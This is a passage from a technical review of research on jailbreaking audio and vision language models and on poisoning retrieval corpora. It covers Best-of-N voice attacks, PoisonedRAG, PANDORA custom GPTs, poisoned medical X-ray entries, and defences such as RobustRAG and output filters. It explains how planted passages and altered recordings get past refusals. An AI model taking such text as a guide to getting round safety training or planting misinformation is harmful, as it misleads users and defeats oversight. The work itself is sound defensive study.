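These answers are also difficult to judge because textbook science and usable help can look alike, and GPT-4.1 was the only judge. Of the 170 answers from Llama 4 Scout that gave instructions with a warning, it counted 155 as successful attacks. That may well be right, but a second judge or a sample of human labels would make the figures much more convincing. For the image tests, the researchers also left out types of sample that had worked poorly on their target models, which probably raised the success rates.

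The differences between providers also need careful interpretation. GLM-4.5V and GPT-4o resisted the weapons pictures better than Llama 4, with peak success rates between 17% and 24%. Changing the speed of spoken requests about child sexual exploitation succeeded 63% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro, while no alteration reached 25% on the other two audio models. Each of those percentages comes from about 30 requests, so 63% is 19 of them. The paper also calls Gemini resistant to images and Llama 4 robust to audio, but it lists no Gemini model in its image tests and no Llama model in its audio tests.

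### What speech adds

A recording carries tone, accent, speed and background noise as well as words. If a product gives the model only a transcript, these can affect the model only by causing transcription errors. A model that takes audio directly also receives these features, and its safety training may not have covered harmful requests spoken in an angry voice or over loud music.

It is not always clear which kind of product a user is talking to. OpenAI has not disclosed how GPT-4o's voice mode handles sound. Tests by Hughes and colleagues suggested that it first detects whether someone is speaking, which limited its response to other noises. GPT-4o and Gemini could both tell when speech had been sped up, but neither was good at recognising a speaker's emotion.

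Researchers have studied audio attacks much less than image attacks. Of 65 works on attacking multimodal models that Jain and colleagues compared in detail, 58 involve images or video and nine involve audio. Some of the audio attacks resemble attacks on pixels, because a sound wave is also a series of numbers that an attacker with the model's weights can adjust gradually.

Hughes and colleagues compared typed and spoken jailbreaks by placing each of 164 jailbreak introductions before a set of harmful requests and testing both forms. On Gemini 1.5 Flash, the average success rate was 33.8% for speech and 5.4% for text. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, the rates were 5.8% and 1.4%. The introductions came from an automated search that attacked Flash, partly in spoken form, which may have favoured speech. Even so, 161 of the 164 worked better on Flash when spoken, which is strong evidence that its refusals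 did not carry over fully from text to speech.

*StyleBreak* (2025) reports that audio attacks succeeded markedly more often than text-only attacks on four open models. *Now You Hear Me* (2026) found that changing the style of delivery strengthened both a text jailbreak read aloud and an existing audio attack.

*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest recent comparison. It tested five attacks on ten open models, using 100 harmful requests in synthetic speech. One attack adds spoken jailbreak text, another puts the request in a story or role-play, and a third hides it among harmless material. The other two are forms of Best-of-N, one varying the voice (language, accent, emotion, age, gender and pace) and the other varying the recording (tempo, pitch, noise, echo and compression). The table shows the average success rates and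 the percentage of 100 harmless requests that the models refused, with all figures in per cent.

| Defence | No attack | Jailbreak text | Story | Hidden request | Best-of-N, voice | Best-of-N, recording | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.1 | 17.6 | 37.6 | 16.5 | 45.8 | 22.3 | 17.1 |
| Input guardrail | 4.4 | 0.4 | 16.2 | 15.2 | 44.1 | 18.9 | 30.7 |
| Defensive system prompt | 0.3 | 7.3 | 9.7 | 9.3 | 9.8 | 2.2 | 46.1 |

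Varying the voice was the most successful attack, but two features of the test favour it. The test counts an attack on a request as successful if any of several versions works, which is easier than succeeding in a single attempt. The variations also include translation into other languages, which changes the words as well as the sound, and Derner and Batistič's results with Valencian show how much language alone can matter. The story succeeded on 37.6% of requests without any variation of the voice, so an attacker who writes well may not need to alter the audio.

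### Limiting attempts and checking answers

In Feng and colleagues' test, a guardrail classifier called VoiceShield stopped nearly all the spoken jailbreak text but hardly affected Best-of-N with varied voices. Best-of-N tries several versions of each request, and the attacker needs only one that the classifier misses. The defensive system prompt worked much better, but with it the models refused 46% of harmless requests, too many for most products.

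Changing the input before it reaches the model, for instance by resampling the sound, is a poor defense against random variation. It can make a particular recording less likely to work. Hughes and colleagues found that speeding up the speech by 10% before applying the same alterations made successful attacks ten times less reliable. But their method doesn't depend on any particular recording, because the attacker can randomly generate another.

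An operator can instead limit the number of attempts. Hughes and colleagues' results show that a limit of 50 attempts per request would have reduced the ASR of their text attack from 89% to roughly 42% on GPT-4o, from 78% to roughly 34% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and from 50% to roughly 8% on Gemini 1.5 Pro. A limit therefore helps most when the model is already hard to break. OpenAI's rate limits slowed the researchers, who tested only 74 of their 159 requests in one set of speech tests on GPT-4o.

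But an attacker can open more accounts or make each attempt more likely to succeed. Hughes and colleagues did the latter by combining random variation with jailbreak introductions. Even with a limit of 50 attempts, spoken requests to Gemini 1.5 Pro and images sent to Gemini 1.5 Flash could then match the attack success rates they had reached after 6,000 attempts without an introduction. The spoken requests took 31 attempts and the images took three.

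Best-of-N should also be easy to notice, because every version contains the same request. An operator could correct the spelling, extract the words from a picture or transcribe a recording, and compare the result with the account's earlier messages. A long run of refusals on one subject is also suspicious. This is an inference from how the attack works, and Feng and colleagues did not include such a detector among their defences. A detector would have to avoid flagging people who repeat themselves because of a bad line or an unfamiliar accent, and an attacker could spread the attempts over many accounts or mix them with other questions.

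Output filters largely avoid the variation, but they have to be very reliable. To keep the chance of a single success in 10,000 independent attempts below 1%, the model and filter together must let through fewer than about one harmful answer in a million attempts. If the model complies once in 1,000 attempts, the filter can miss no more than one harmful answer in 1,000. In practice, a filter's mistakes are unlikely to be independent. Trying again doesn't help the attacker if the filter always recognises the answer to a certain question, and the filter offers no protection if it consistently misses that answer.

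The filter also has to act before the model reveals harmful information. Hughes and colleagues attacked Cygnet, a system from the company Gray Swan that combines undisclosed defences with *circuit breaking*, which disrupts a model's internal activations when it starts to produce harmful content. The standard attack succeeded on only 5% of requests, but a version adapted to Cygnet succeeded on 67% or 86% (the paper gives both figures). In 90% of the answers that the judge marked harmful, the defence cut in only after the model had revealed some of the information. Holding back each part of an answer until a filter has checked it would prevent this, but it would add a delay that users of a voice assistant would notice more than readers of text.

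For speech, Kumar and colleagues suggest giving the model both the recording and its transcript and comparing its responses. If it refuses the transcript but answers the recording, something in the sound has probably got past its safety training. They had not yet tested the idea, and it could double the cost of each request. It would also miss the story attack, because the words themselves persuade the model and both versions get the same answer.

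## Planted documents in a retrieval corpus

*Corpus poisoning* means adding or altering documents so that the retriever picks them and they change the model's answer. An attacker can do this without sending the model any requests, whereas Best-of-N can take thousands. The best-known example is the attack in *PoisonedRAG* by Zou, Geng and colleagues (2025, first released in 2024), a different team from the one that devised GCG. They added five passages per question to corpora of millions of passages, and the models they tested then gave the attacker's answer to about nine in ten questions.

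### Two conditions for a planted passage

The attacker picks a question, such as how much an employee may spend on a hotel in Lyon, and a false answer to it. Zou and colleagues assume the attacker cannot read the corpus or query the language model. In their black-box version, the attacker also knows nothing about the retriever. In the white-box version, the attacker has the retriever's weights, which is plausible because many systems use a public retriever.

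The retriever scores each passage *T* against the question *Q* by

*s*(*Q*, *T*) = sim(*f*(*Q*), *g*(*T*))

where *f* and *g* are encoders that turn the question and the passage into embeddings, and sim measures how close the two embeddings are. The *k* passages with the highest scores go to the model. From this, Zou and colleagues derive two conditions:

- The *retrieval condition*: the planted passage is among the *k* highest-scoring passages for the target question.
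- The *generation condition*: the model gives the attacker's answer when the planted passage is its only context. A passage that can do this alone is also more likely to prevail alongside others.

The conditions can conflict. A passage that only repeated the question would score very highly but contain no answer, while a persuasive false statement might be worded too differently from the question to reach the top results. Zou and colleagues therefore built each passage from two parts, one for each condition. They also tested passages that met only one condition. The table gives results for Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with a corpus drawn from Wikipedia.

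| Planted text | Share of retrieved passages that were planted | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 100% | 3% |
| Text optimised with GCG to force the answer | 0% | 2% |
| The false statement alone | 48% | 69% |
| Both parts together | 96% | 97% |

The text in the third row contains nothing aimed at the retriever. On HotpotQA, a second set of questions, the false statement alone made up 99% of the retrieved passages and succeeded every time. Ordinary misinformation on the right subject can evidently meet both conditions, even if its author knows nothing about retrieval-augmented generation.

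### Five planted passages among millions

Zou and colleagues chose 100 questions for each of three corpora and planted five passages per question. The retriever, Contriever, returned five passages for each question. The ranges below cover eight models: PaLM 2, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 2 and three versions of Vicuna. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of target questions for which the model gave the attacker's answer.

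| Corpus | Passages in the corpus | ASR, black-box | ASR, white-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (Wikipedia) | 2,681,468 | 88–97% | 94–99% |
| HotpotQA (Wikipedia) | 5,233,329 | 93–99% | 91–99% |
| MS-MARCO (web pages) | 8,841,823 | 89–96% | 74–93% |

Results changed little with two other retrievers, a fine-tuned Contriever and ANCE. A program counted an attack as successful if the false answer appeared anywhere in the output. When the researchers read the answers, the attack success rate against GPT-4 on Natural Questions fell from 97% to 92%. Developers have since replaced all of these models.

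A large corpus gives less protection than it seems to, because the retriever scores each passage separately and passages on other subjects don't dilute the planted ones. Only genuine passages about the same question compete with them, and here five planted passages filled nearly all of the five available places. The system's instructions also required the model to answer from the passages it was given, so the 97% success rate reflects a model following its instructions with almost no true information to draw on.

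An appendix to the 2024 version of *PoisonedRAG* gives a better idea of what happens when planted passages compete with others. It sets how many of the five retrieved passages are planted and reports the black-box ASR for each number.

| Corpus | 1 planted | 2 planted | 3 planted | 4 planted | 5 planted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 48% | 76% | 84% | 90% | 100% |
| HotpotQA | 54% | 64% | 78% | 88% | 100% |
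| MS-MARCO | 44% | 65% | 84% | 93% | 99% |

When only one of the five retrieved passages was planted, the model still gave the attacker's answer about half the time. The other four did not always contain the right answer, since the system answered only 70% to 83% of the questions correctly before the attack. When they did contain it, the model could still answer correctly. For example, when asked who wrote a Christmas carol, GPT-4 received a planted passage naming one man and a genuine passage naming another, and it gave the true author.

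Later attacks need fewer passages. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limits the attacker to one passage per question and reports better results than earlier methods. Chang, Li and colleagues also poison a single document in *One Shot Dominance*. They criticize earlier attacks for either needing several documents, which makes the attacks easier to notice, or working only on simple questions.

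The original attack also worked when another team tested it, though less consistently. Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, reran it on two small open models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B, with one planted passage among ten and the rest from Google Search. The models gave the attacker's answer to 80% and 76% of questions from RealtimeQA, a set about current events, but to only 37% and 38% of those from Natural Questions. The experiment assumes the planted passage has already reached the top ten, so it tests the generation condition but not the retrieval condition.

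### False answers, followed instructions and refused requests

*PoisonedRAG* plants documents to make the model give a false answer. Other attacks plant them to make the model follow an instruction or give an answer that it would otherwise refuse. Writers often call all three kinds of attack "poisoning", but each kind requires different defences.

A false hotel limit is not the kind of harmful content that safety training teaches models to recognise, and the passage stating it contains no command for an injection detector to find. The model is summarising its sources, as it should. Zou and colleagues treat jailbreaking as a separate goal.

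A planted document can instruct the model directly. Zou and colleagues planted instructions to give a false answer, which succeeded 62% of the time on Natural Questions, 93% on HotpotQA and 71% on MS-MARCO. These instructions did worse than false statements, largely because the retriever picked them less often. Xiang and colleagues placed the passage directly among the retrieved results, and the instruction then did better than the false statement in three of four comparisons. On Natural Questions, it succeeded 85% of the time with Mistral and 93% with Llama 2. Both teams used instructions only to obtain wrong answers. An instruction can also make an assistant do things that a false statement about hotels cannot, such as send a user's data to an outsider.

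In *PANDORA*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2024) pursued the third aim, a jailbreak. OpenAI lets customers build "custom GPTs", versions of ChatGPT with their own instructions and uploaded files. They built four, each with documents about one kind of forbidden content: adult material, abuse, violations of privacy and illegal activity. They asked each custom GPT ten questions and judged the answers by hand for relevance and detail. The attack succeeded 64.3% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 34.8% on GPT-4. Asking ChatGPT the same questions directly succeeded 3.0% of the time on GPT-3.5 and 1.0% on GPT-4. The attack's success on GPT-4 ranged from 19% for adult content to 56% for privacy violations.

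This threat differs from an outsider planting a document because the attacker built the assistant, uploaded its files and wrote its instructions, and could then share it with anyone who wanted a ChatGPT that answers such questions. The experiment doesn't show how much the documents contributed, because the custom GPTs differed from plain ChatGPT in their instructions as well as their files. Testing the same instructions with harmless files would have separated the effect of the documents' content from that of the instructions. The control matters because An and colleagues found that even harmless documents can weaken refusals.

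It is also unclear how much an attacker gains. The uploaded files already contained forbidden material, which the assistant was asked to rephrase and extend, so some of the successful attacks may have given the user little that was not already in the files. Deng and colleagues call their evaluation preliminary and report its size inconsistently, as either 50 or 100 attempts per category.

A planted document can also stop the system from answering. Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2025), in *Machine Against the RAG*, call this jamming and the planted texts "blocker documents". They report that existing safety metrics do not capture a model's vulnerability to jamming. A metric that rewards refusals could count a jammed system as safe.

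### Altered images in a medical corpus

A corpus can hold images as well as text. In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) attacked systems that help interpret chest X-rays and tissue slides. Given a new scan, such a system looks for the most similar image in its corpus and passes that image and its written report to a vision-language model. In a planted entry, the image meets the retrieval condition and the report meets the generation condition.

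The attacker doesn't know which scans doctors will submit. Earlier attacks on multimodal corpora, such as MM-PoisonRAG and Poisoned-MRAG (both 2025), mostly assumed that the attacker did, according to Yang and colleagues. Their own method, M3Att, takes advantage of the fact that chest X-rays look much alike. It groups a sample of the corpus into 40 clusters and computes an average embedding μ near the centre of each. It then alters one image per cluster to

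maximise cos(*f*(*x* + δ), μ) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where *f* is the retriever's image encoder, cos is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, *x* the original image and δ the change to it. The limit ε is 16/255, the same faint perturbation that Qi and colleagues applied to their panda. An image near the centre of a cluster is similar to many scans that the attacker has never seen. In one example, the share of queries that had a particular planted image among their top five results rose from 0.01% to 5%.

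Changing the report takes more care than changing a trivia answer because a model with medical knowledge tends to reject or correct obvious errors. M3Att therefore changes points on which doctors could reasonably disagree. It uses a language model to alter the severity of a finding, replace a diagnosis with one that looks similar on the scan, or change the urgency of the recommendation.

Yang and colleagues tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Claude 4.5 and LLaVA-Med, a medical model. Planted entries made up less than 1% of each corpus. Performance fell by 8.78% on average compared with a clean corpus, but some drops were larger. On multiple-choice questions about one X-ray collection, scored so that 0 is the level of guessing and 100 is perfect, GPT-5 scored 74.7 without retrieval and 81.2 with a clean corpus. With a poisoned corpus and CLIP as the retriever, it scored 70.3, which is lower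 than its score without retrieval. It scored 44.4 on the questions for which a planted entry was retrieved, but those questions may have been harder than average, and the main results don't include a clean-corpus score for them alone.

The attack needed both the altered images and the planted reports. Performance recovered when the researchers either left the images unaltered or restored the genuine reports. The main test favoured the attack in one respect, because the system retrieved only one entry at a time and so had no second report that could contradict the planted one.

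### Who can write to the corpus

These experiments begin after the attacker has put something into the corpus. How hard that is varies greatly from one system to another.

Anyone can publish a web page, but it has to rank highly in a search engine to be retrieved. Xiang and colleagues think an attacker is unlikely to control most of the top results, so they concentrate on one planted passage in ten. Anyone can edit Wikipedia too. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate, from work on poisoning training data, that an attacker could maliciously alter at least 6.5% of its documents. They tested their own black-box attack by adding passages to a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which held 21,015,324 passages, and it succeeded 94% to 100% of the time. They did not edit the live site, so this result does not account for volunteers who might have removed the false text before the assistant's operator copied it.

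Employees can add documents to a company's wiki, and anyone who can send an email can add to a corpus that includes mailboxes. A hospital's image archive is probably much harder for an outsider to reach. Yang and colleagues built their corpora from public research datasets, and someone who contributed to such a dataset could poison systems that use it without access to a hospital's archive. M3Att also needs a sample of images that resembles the corpus, which the researchers argue an attacker can obtain by querying the system.

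*PoisonedRAG* also requires the attacker to predict the question, though not its exact wording. Zou and colleagues tested rewording as a defence by having GPT-4 reword each question five ways before retrieval. The black-box attack still succeeded on 87% of the rewordings for Natural Questions, 93% for HotpotQA and 79% for MS-MARCO, so a user's choice of words offers little protection.

In the black-box test, only 0.3% of 1,000 other questions retrieved a planted passage, and none of the answers changed. An operator who checked a random sample of answers would almost certainly miss the attack.

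Many systems add a *reranker*, a second model that compares the retrieved passages with the question more carefully and reorders them. Zou and colleagues did not report testing a standard reranker, but they tested CRAG, which uses a small model to assess the quality of the retrieved passages, and Self-RAG, whose model is trained to evaluate its sources and its own answers. The attack still succeeded 70% to 87% of the time. CRAG and Self-RAG mainly check relevance, and a passage written to answer a particular question is very relevant to it. A reranker would presumably have the same weakness.

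Searching in several steps helped more. The black-box attack succeeded on 72%, 58% and 52% of questions from the three sets against an agent that chooses its own next search. The agent's searches may have used terms the attacker had not foreseen, or returned more genuine passages.

### Filtering passages

An operator can try to remove planted passages before the model reads them. Zou and colleagues tested a filter based on *perplexity*, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model. The gibberish that GCG produces has high perplexity, but GPT-4 had written most of the planted text, so it read as naturally as the genuine passages. A threshold low enough to catch most planted passages also removed a large share of genuine ones. Removing exact duplicates had no effect because no two planted passages were the same.

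Another defense is to retrieve more passages, so that genuine ones outnumber the planted ones. When the system retrieved 50 passages instead of five, with at most five of them planted, the black-box attack still succeeded on 41% of HotpotQA questions. The success rate rose again when the attacker planted more. An attacker who knows how many passages the system reads can plant enough to match.

Yang and colleagues tried three filters on entries that paired an image with a report. One removed unusually dense or isolated groups of images, another did the same for text, and a third removed entries whose image and report did not match. The retriever still returned the planted entries about as often as before, because their images resembled typical ones and their reports matched the images.

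Neither attack was designed to evade these filters, so the results probably understate what an attacker who knew about them could do. *RevPRAG* (2024) looks for poisoned answers in the model's activations instead of in the passages, so customers of closed models cannot use it.

### Answering from each passage separately

RobustRAG, a system by Xiang and colleagues, tolerates some planted passages instead of trying to identify them. It has the model answer separately from each retrieved passage or small group of passages, so a planted passage can corrupt only the answer that uses it. RobustRAG then combines these answers.

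Suppose the travel assistant retrieves five passages about hotels in Lyon. The true limit is €150, and a planted passage puts it at €400.

With one planted passage, four genuine ones remain. Say that three of them state the limit and the fourth is about train tickets, so from that one the model answers that it doesn't know. The vote is three for €150 and one for €400, and the employee gets the right answer. The planted passage has only one vote, however cleverly its author wrote it. In general, if *k*′ passages are planted, the vote is safe whenever

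*v*₁ − *v*₂ > *k*′

where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the numbers of genuine passages behind the most popular and second most popular answers. Here 3 − 0 is greater than 1.

With three planted passages, only two genuine ones remain, so €400 wins by three votes to two even if both state the limit. Voting is then worse than no defence, because it always returns the attacker's answer if each planted passage works on its own, as the generation condition requires. In Zou and colleagues' tests with three planted passages, a model that read all five together gave the attacker's answer 78% to 84% of the time.

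A filter could reduce the number of planted passages before the vote, as Xiang and colleagues suggest. Suppose it has an 80% chance of catching each planted passage. The right answer wins if at most one of the three gets through, which has a probability of 0.8³ + 3 × 0.2 × 0.8², or about 90%, if the filter's errors are independent. But one author probably wrote all three in the same way, so the filter may either catch them all or miss them all. In that case, the right answer has only an 80% chance of winning.

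Simple voting works for multiple-choice questions. In free text, "€150" and "up to 150 euros a night" are the same answer in different words, so RobustRAG has two other ways to combine answers. The first extracts keywords from each answer, counts each keyword once per answer, and discards those below a threshold of

min(α*n*, β)

where *n* is the number of answers other than "I don't know". The model then writes a final answer from the surviving keywords without seeing the passages. For short answers, Xiang and colleagues set α to 0.2 and β to 3. With ten usable answers, a keyword has to appear in two of them, so one planted passage cannot introduce a word of its own. With five or fewer, the threshold drops to one or less and the planted word survives, although the genuine ones do too.

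The second method works one token at a time. The model reads each passage separately and gives every possible next token a probability. The method adds up each token's probabilities across the passages and picks the token with the highest total. No passage can add more than 1 to any token's total.

The table gives results for Mistral-7B on 100 RealtimeQA questions, with ten retrieved passages and one of them planted.

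| System | Correct without attack | Correct with a planted false statement | Correct with a planted instruction | Guaranteed correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 69% | 16% | 5% | none |
| RobustRAG, keywords | 71% | 72% | 72% | 38% |
| RobustRAG, token by token | 62% | 56% | 57% | 37% |

The last column covers attackers who know about the defence. Because stronger attacks have repeatedly broken defences that looked sound when their designers tested them, Xiang and colleagues calculate every response that RobustRAG could give to each question, whatever the planted passage contained. They count the question only if all of those responses are correct. The result holds even if the attacker knows the algorithm, the model's weights, the corpus and the user's question. The other 62% of questions comprise the 29% that RobustRAG got wrong without any attack and the 33% for which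 the calculation could not rule out a successful attack, though one may not exist. On multiple-choice questions, where simple voting is enough, the guarantee covered 71%, compared with 81% answered correctly without an attack.

The guarantee shrinks as the number of planted passages grows, and it disappears when five of the ten passages are planted. RobustRAG also took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long to answer as ordinary retrieval, and its long answers were usually somewhat worse. Xiang and colleagues have not extended it to questions that require combining facts from several passages, which is difficult when the model reads each passage separately.

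All of this relies on several genuine passages giving the same answer. That is common on the web, but a company may state its hotel limit in only one policy document. One planted passage would then tie the vote, and two would win it. Xiang and colleagues don't break ties by rank or date because an attacker can manipulate both. For such questions, the operator may do better to restrict who can edit the travel policy and have the assistant answer from that document alone.

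## How harmless retrieved documents affect refusals

Restricting who can edit a corpus keeps planted documents out, but untampered documents can also change how a model behaves. An and colleagues asked eleven models harmful questions, with and without passages from Wikipedia. Eight of the models gave unsafe answers markedly more often with the passages, although few of the passages contained anything harmful. Nobody had attacked the corpus or disguised the questions, so a user could get answers that a model would otherwise refuse to give just by asking the same questions through a system with a search component.

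### Eleven models and 5,592 questions

The 5,592 questions came from nine public datasets and covered 16 categories of risk, from malware to unlicensed legal advice. Each model answered every question three times, once from its own knowledge, once from the five retrieved passages alone, and once from both. The last two settings gave nearly the same results, so the figures below are for passages alone. Llama Guard 2, a guardrail classifier from Meta, labelled each answer safe or unsafe.

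An and colleagues also checked the passages, calling one unsafe only if both Llama Guard 2 and Llama-3-70B found a harmful answer to the question in it. They then removed false alarms by hand. A set of five passages counted as unsafe if any one of them was. Only 5.3% of the sets were unsafe, mostly on questions about malware, where an article on a historically famous program could help answer a request for a new one.

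The table gives the percentage of answers that were unsafe. The last column is the average of the two before it, weighted by the shares of safe and unsafe sets.

| Model | No passages | Safe set of passages | Unsafe set of passages | All questions with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.3 | 7.8 | 26.1 | 8.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 7.9 | 31.5 | 9.2 |
| Llama-2-70B | 0.5 | 2.7 | 11.2 | 3.2 |
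| Llama-3-70B | 1.8 | 6.9 | 34.6 | 8.4 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 3.5 | 11.7 | 49.2 | 13.7 |
| GPT-4o | 3.6 | 11.4 | 38.3 | 12.8 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 8.7 | 19.9 | 60.3 | 22.0 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5 | 35.0 | 73.9 | 37.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3 | 0.7 | 6.8 | 1.0 |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4 | 2.2 | 15.9 | 2.9 |
| Zephyr-7B | 38.5 | 36.7 | 76.9 | 38.8 |

For Llama-3-8B, the calculation is

0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% = 7.5% + 1.7% = 9.2%

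About 5,296 questions had safe sets of retrieved passages and 296 had unsafe sets. The model gave roughly 418 unsafe answers with the safe sets and 93 with the unsafe ones. An unsafe answer was four times as likely with an unsafe set, but safe sets were 18 times as common, so about 82% of the unsafe answers came with safe sets.

If every unsafe passage had been removed and the affected questions had then behaved like the rest, the rate of unsafe answers would have fallen only from 9.2% to 7.9%, still far above 0.3%. Mistakes in labelling the passages are also unlikely to explain the increase. If safe passages had no effect and unsafe ones led to unsafe answers 31.5% of the time, about 28% of the sets would have to be unsafe to reach 9.2% overall, more than five times the share that An and colleagues found.

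Mistakes in labelling the answers are harder to rule out. Llama Guard 2 agreed with another widely used judge 85% of the time. Without retrieved passages, Llama-3-8B nearly always gave a flat refusal, which is easy to label. A summary of an encyclopedia article on a dangerous subject is harder to label, so some of the extra unsafe answers may be safe answers labelled unsafe.

The passages also changed which subjects were risky. Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers in seven of the 16 categories without the passages and in all 16 with them, including misinformation, adult content and political campaigning. Other models given the same passages changed in different ways, which again suggests that the passages' content was not the only cause.

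### The three exceptions

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 0.3% to about 1%, the lowest of any model given passages. It was also the best at answering harmless questions from retrieved text, so its low rate did not come from a failure to read the passages.

An and colleagues gave each of eleven models 445 harmless questions whose answers were in the retrieved passages. Gemma-7B answered only 42.5% correctly and refused 22.2%, often saying that the passages had no relevant information. The other ten models answered 64% to 78% correctly and refused fewer than 5%. A model that misses harmless answers in its passages will probably miss harmful ones too, which would explain Gemma's low rate of unsafe answers. An operator who chose Gemma for its safety score could lose that safety by replacing it with a more capable model.

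Zephyr hardly changed because it was already unsafe. Its makers had fine-tuned it from Mistral without keeping the safety training.

Apart from Gemma, the models ranked in roughly the same order of safety with retrieved passages as without them. The size of the increase in unsafe answers was much less predictable. Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B were as safe as Claude without passages, but gave eight or nine times as many unsafe answers as Claude when all three were given passages. Testing the models only without passages would have missed this difference.

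### How a safe passage can lead to an unsafe answer

An and colleagues read a sample of the unsafe answers the model gave when the retrieved passages were safe, and found two patterns. In the first, the model used harmless information for a harmful purpose. One passage described how police use GPS trackers to follow a fleeing car, and the model turned it into advice on evading them. Another explained why people deny climate change and how to respond, and the model used it to write a speech denying climate change.

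In the second pattern, the model added harmful information from its own knowledge, despite instructions to use only the documents. Some models often ignored that instruction. When given five random passages with each harmless question, Phi-3-Medium answered 28.8% of the questions correctly, although the passages were unlikely to contain the answers. Llama-3-8B answered only 0.3% correctly, so it normally followed the instruction. It is therefore odd that it sometimes answered harmful questions with knowledge it would have withheld if asked directly.

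An and colleagues suspect that relevant passages make a subject seem safe to discuss, and that once a model has decided to answer, it draws on whatever it knows in order to help. They did not test this by examining the models' internals. Their comparison also changed the instruction from "use your own knowledge" to "use the documents", so it cannot fully separate the effect of the passages from the effect of being asked to summarise sources.

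### A benchmark with four conditions

At least three explanations fit these results. The corpus may contain more harmful information than it appears to. A long input may weaken the effect of safety training, regardless of its content. Text on a dangerous subject may also lead the model to output information about that subject that it learned in training. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) designed a test to distinguish between these explanations.

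They used no retriever, because a poor one could make a model look safe by missing the harmful article. Claude Sonnet 4.5 read Wikipedia articles and wrote harmful questions that the articles could help answer. The researchers then put 346 of these questions, in 20 categories, to five open models under four conditions:

- no documents
- the article with the answer
- articles on the same subject without the answer
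- random articles on harmless subjects

The explanations make different predictions about how adding documents affects harmful answers. The table shows these predictions beside the results. An answer counted as harmful if at least two of three safety classifiers judged it harmful.

| | Answer present | On topic, no answer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction if harmful content is the cause | higher | same | same |
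| Prediction if length is the cause | higher | higher | higher |
| Prediction if the subject is the cause | higher | higher | same |
| Result for Gemma-3-12B, Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-3-8B | higher | about the same or lower | lower |
| Result for Phi-4-14B | higher | slightly higher | lower |
| Result for Qwen-2.5-7B | higher | clearly higher | lower |

Documents that contained the answer made responses more harmful in every model. For on-topic documents without the answer, the increase was clear only in Qwen. For example, Qwen refused a question about dispersing a chemical agent when it had no documents. With on-topic articles, it said they did not contain the details but then discussed how to do it anyway. With articles about rivers and gardening, it said the information was missing and stopped.

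The low rate with random documents may reflect a lack of relevant information rather than good judgement. Indira Saravanan and Fraser separated safety refusals from refusals for lack of information, and found that the second kind became more common as the documents became less relevant. Refusals of this kind offer no protection once the retriever finds a document that answers the question. When asked about a way to cause fatal car accidents, Phi-4 refused on ethical grounds if it had no documents, but when given articles about gardening, it said only that the articles did not cover the question.

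### Accuracy is not the same as harm

*RAG-Safety-Bench* also measures whether answers to harmful questions were correct. Claude Opus 4.7 compared each response with a summary of the expected answer. On a sample of 100, it agreed with one human annotator on 95% and with another on 96%. The next table gives accuracy in per cent, not the share of answers that the safety judges called harmful. Its last column comes from MIRAGE, a separate benchmark of harmless questions, and shows how well each model can use a document that contains the answer.

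| Model | Harmful question, no documents | Harmful question, answer present | Harmful question, on topic | Harmful question, random | Harmless question, answer present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7 | 74.9 | 8.7 | 2.0 | 90.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4 | 41.3 | 4.3 | 0.3 | 87.8 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0 | 90.7 | 18.8 | 0.9 | 84.4 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4 | 41.0 | 12.7 | 3.2 | 91.9 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9 | 82.9 | 17.3 | 2.3 | 82.4 |

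All five models used documents well on harmless questions, so none was safe just because it used documents poorly, as Gemma-7B was. When the document held the answer, Llama and Phi answered about half as many harmful questions as harmless ones, which suggests that some of their safety training survived. Qwen and Ministral answered at least as many harmful questions as harmless ones. Models that were more accurate on harmless questions tended to be less accurate on harmful ones (a correlation of −0.70), the opposite of what Indira Saravanan and Fraser had expected. Five models are too few to conclude that more capable models are generally safer.

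Accuracy and judged harm do not always match. The safety judges passed some correct answers because they described historical events or were labelled as educational, and Indira Saravanan and Fraser think many of these should have been flagged. A harmful answer can also differ from the expected one. With on-topic documents, Qwen's accuracy rose only from 15.9% to 17.3%, but its judged harm clearly increased. It was evidently supplying other dangerous material, as in its answer about the chemical agent. A test that checked only for the expected answer would have missed this.

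The safety judges often disagreed with one another as well. A common measure of agreement is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

where *p*ₒ is how often two judges agree and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. The two judges that agreed best, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard, reached 0.66. ShieldGemma reached only 0.47 and 0.48 with the other two. A related measure for all three judges and the accuracy label together, Fleiss's kappa, was 0.56.

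Overall, the three judges flagged similar shares of the answers (14.1% for Llama Guard, 16.9% for ShieldGemma and 19.6% for WildGuard), but they differed much more on some subjects. ShieldGemma flagged 0.2% of answers about fraud, compared with 16.2% for WildGuard, and 4.2% of answers about cyberattacks, compared with 24.0% for Llama Guard. ShieldGemma applies four policies, on dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexual material, and none plainly covers fraud. For such questions, flagging an answer by majority vote in effect required the other two judges to agree. All three judges ranked the four conditions in broadly the same order, so the comparison between conditions is more reliable than any single percentage.

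### Which explanation fits

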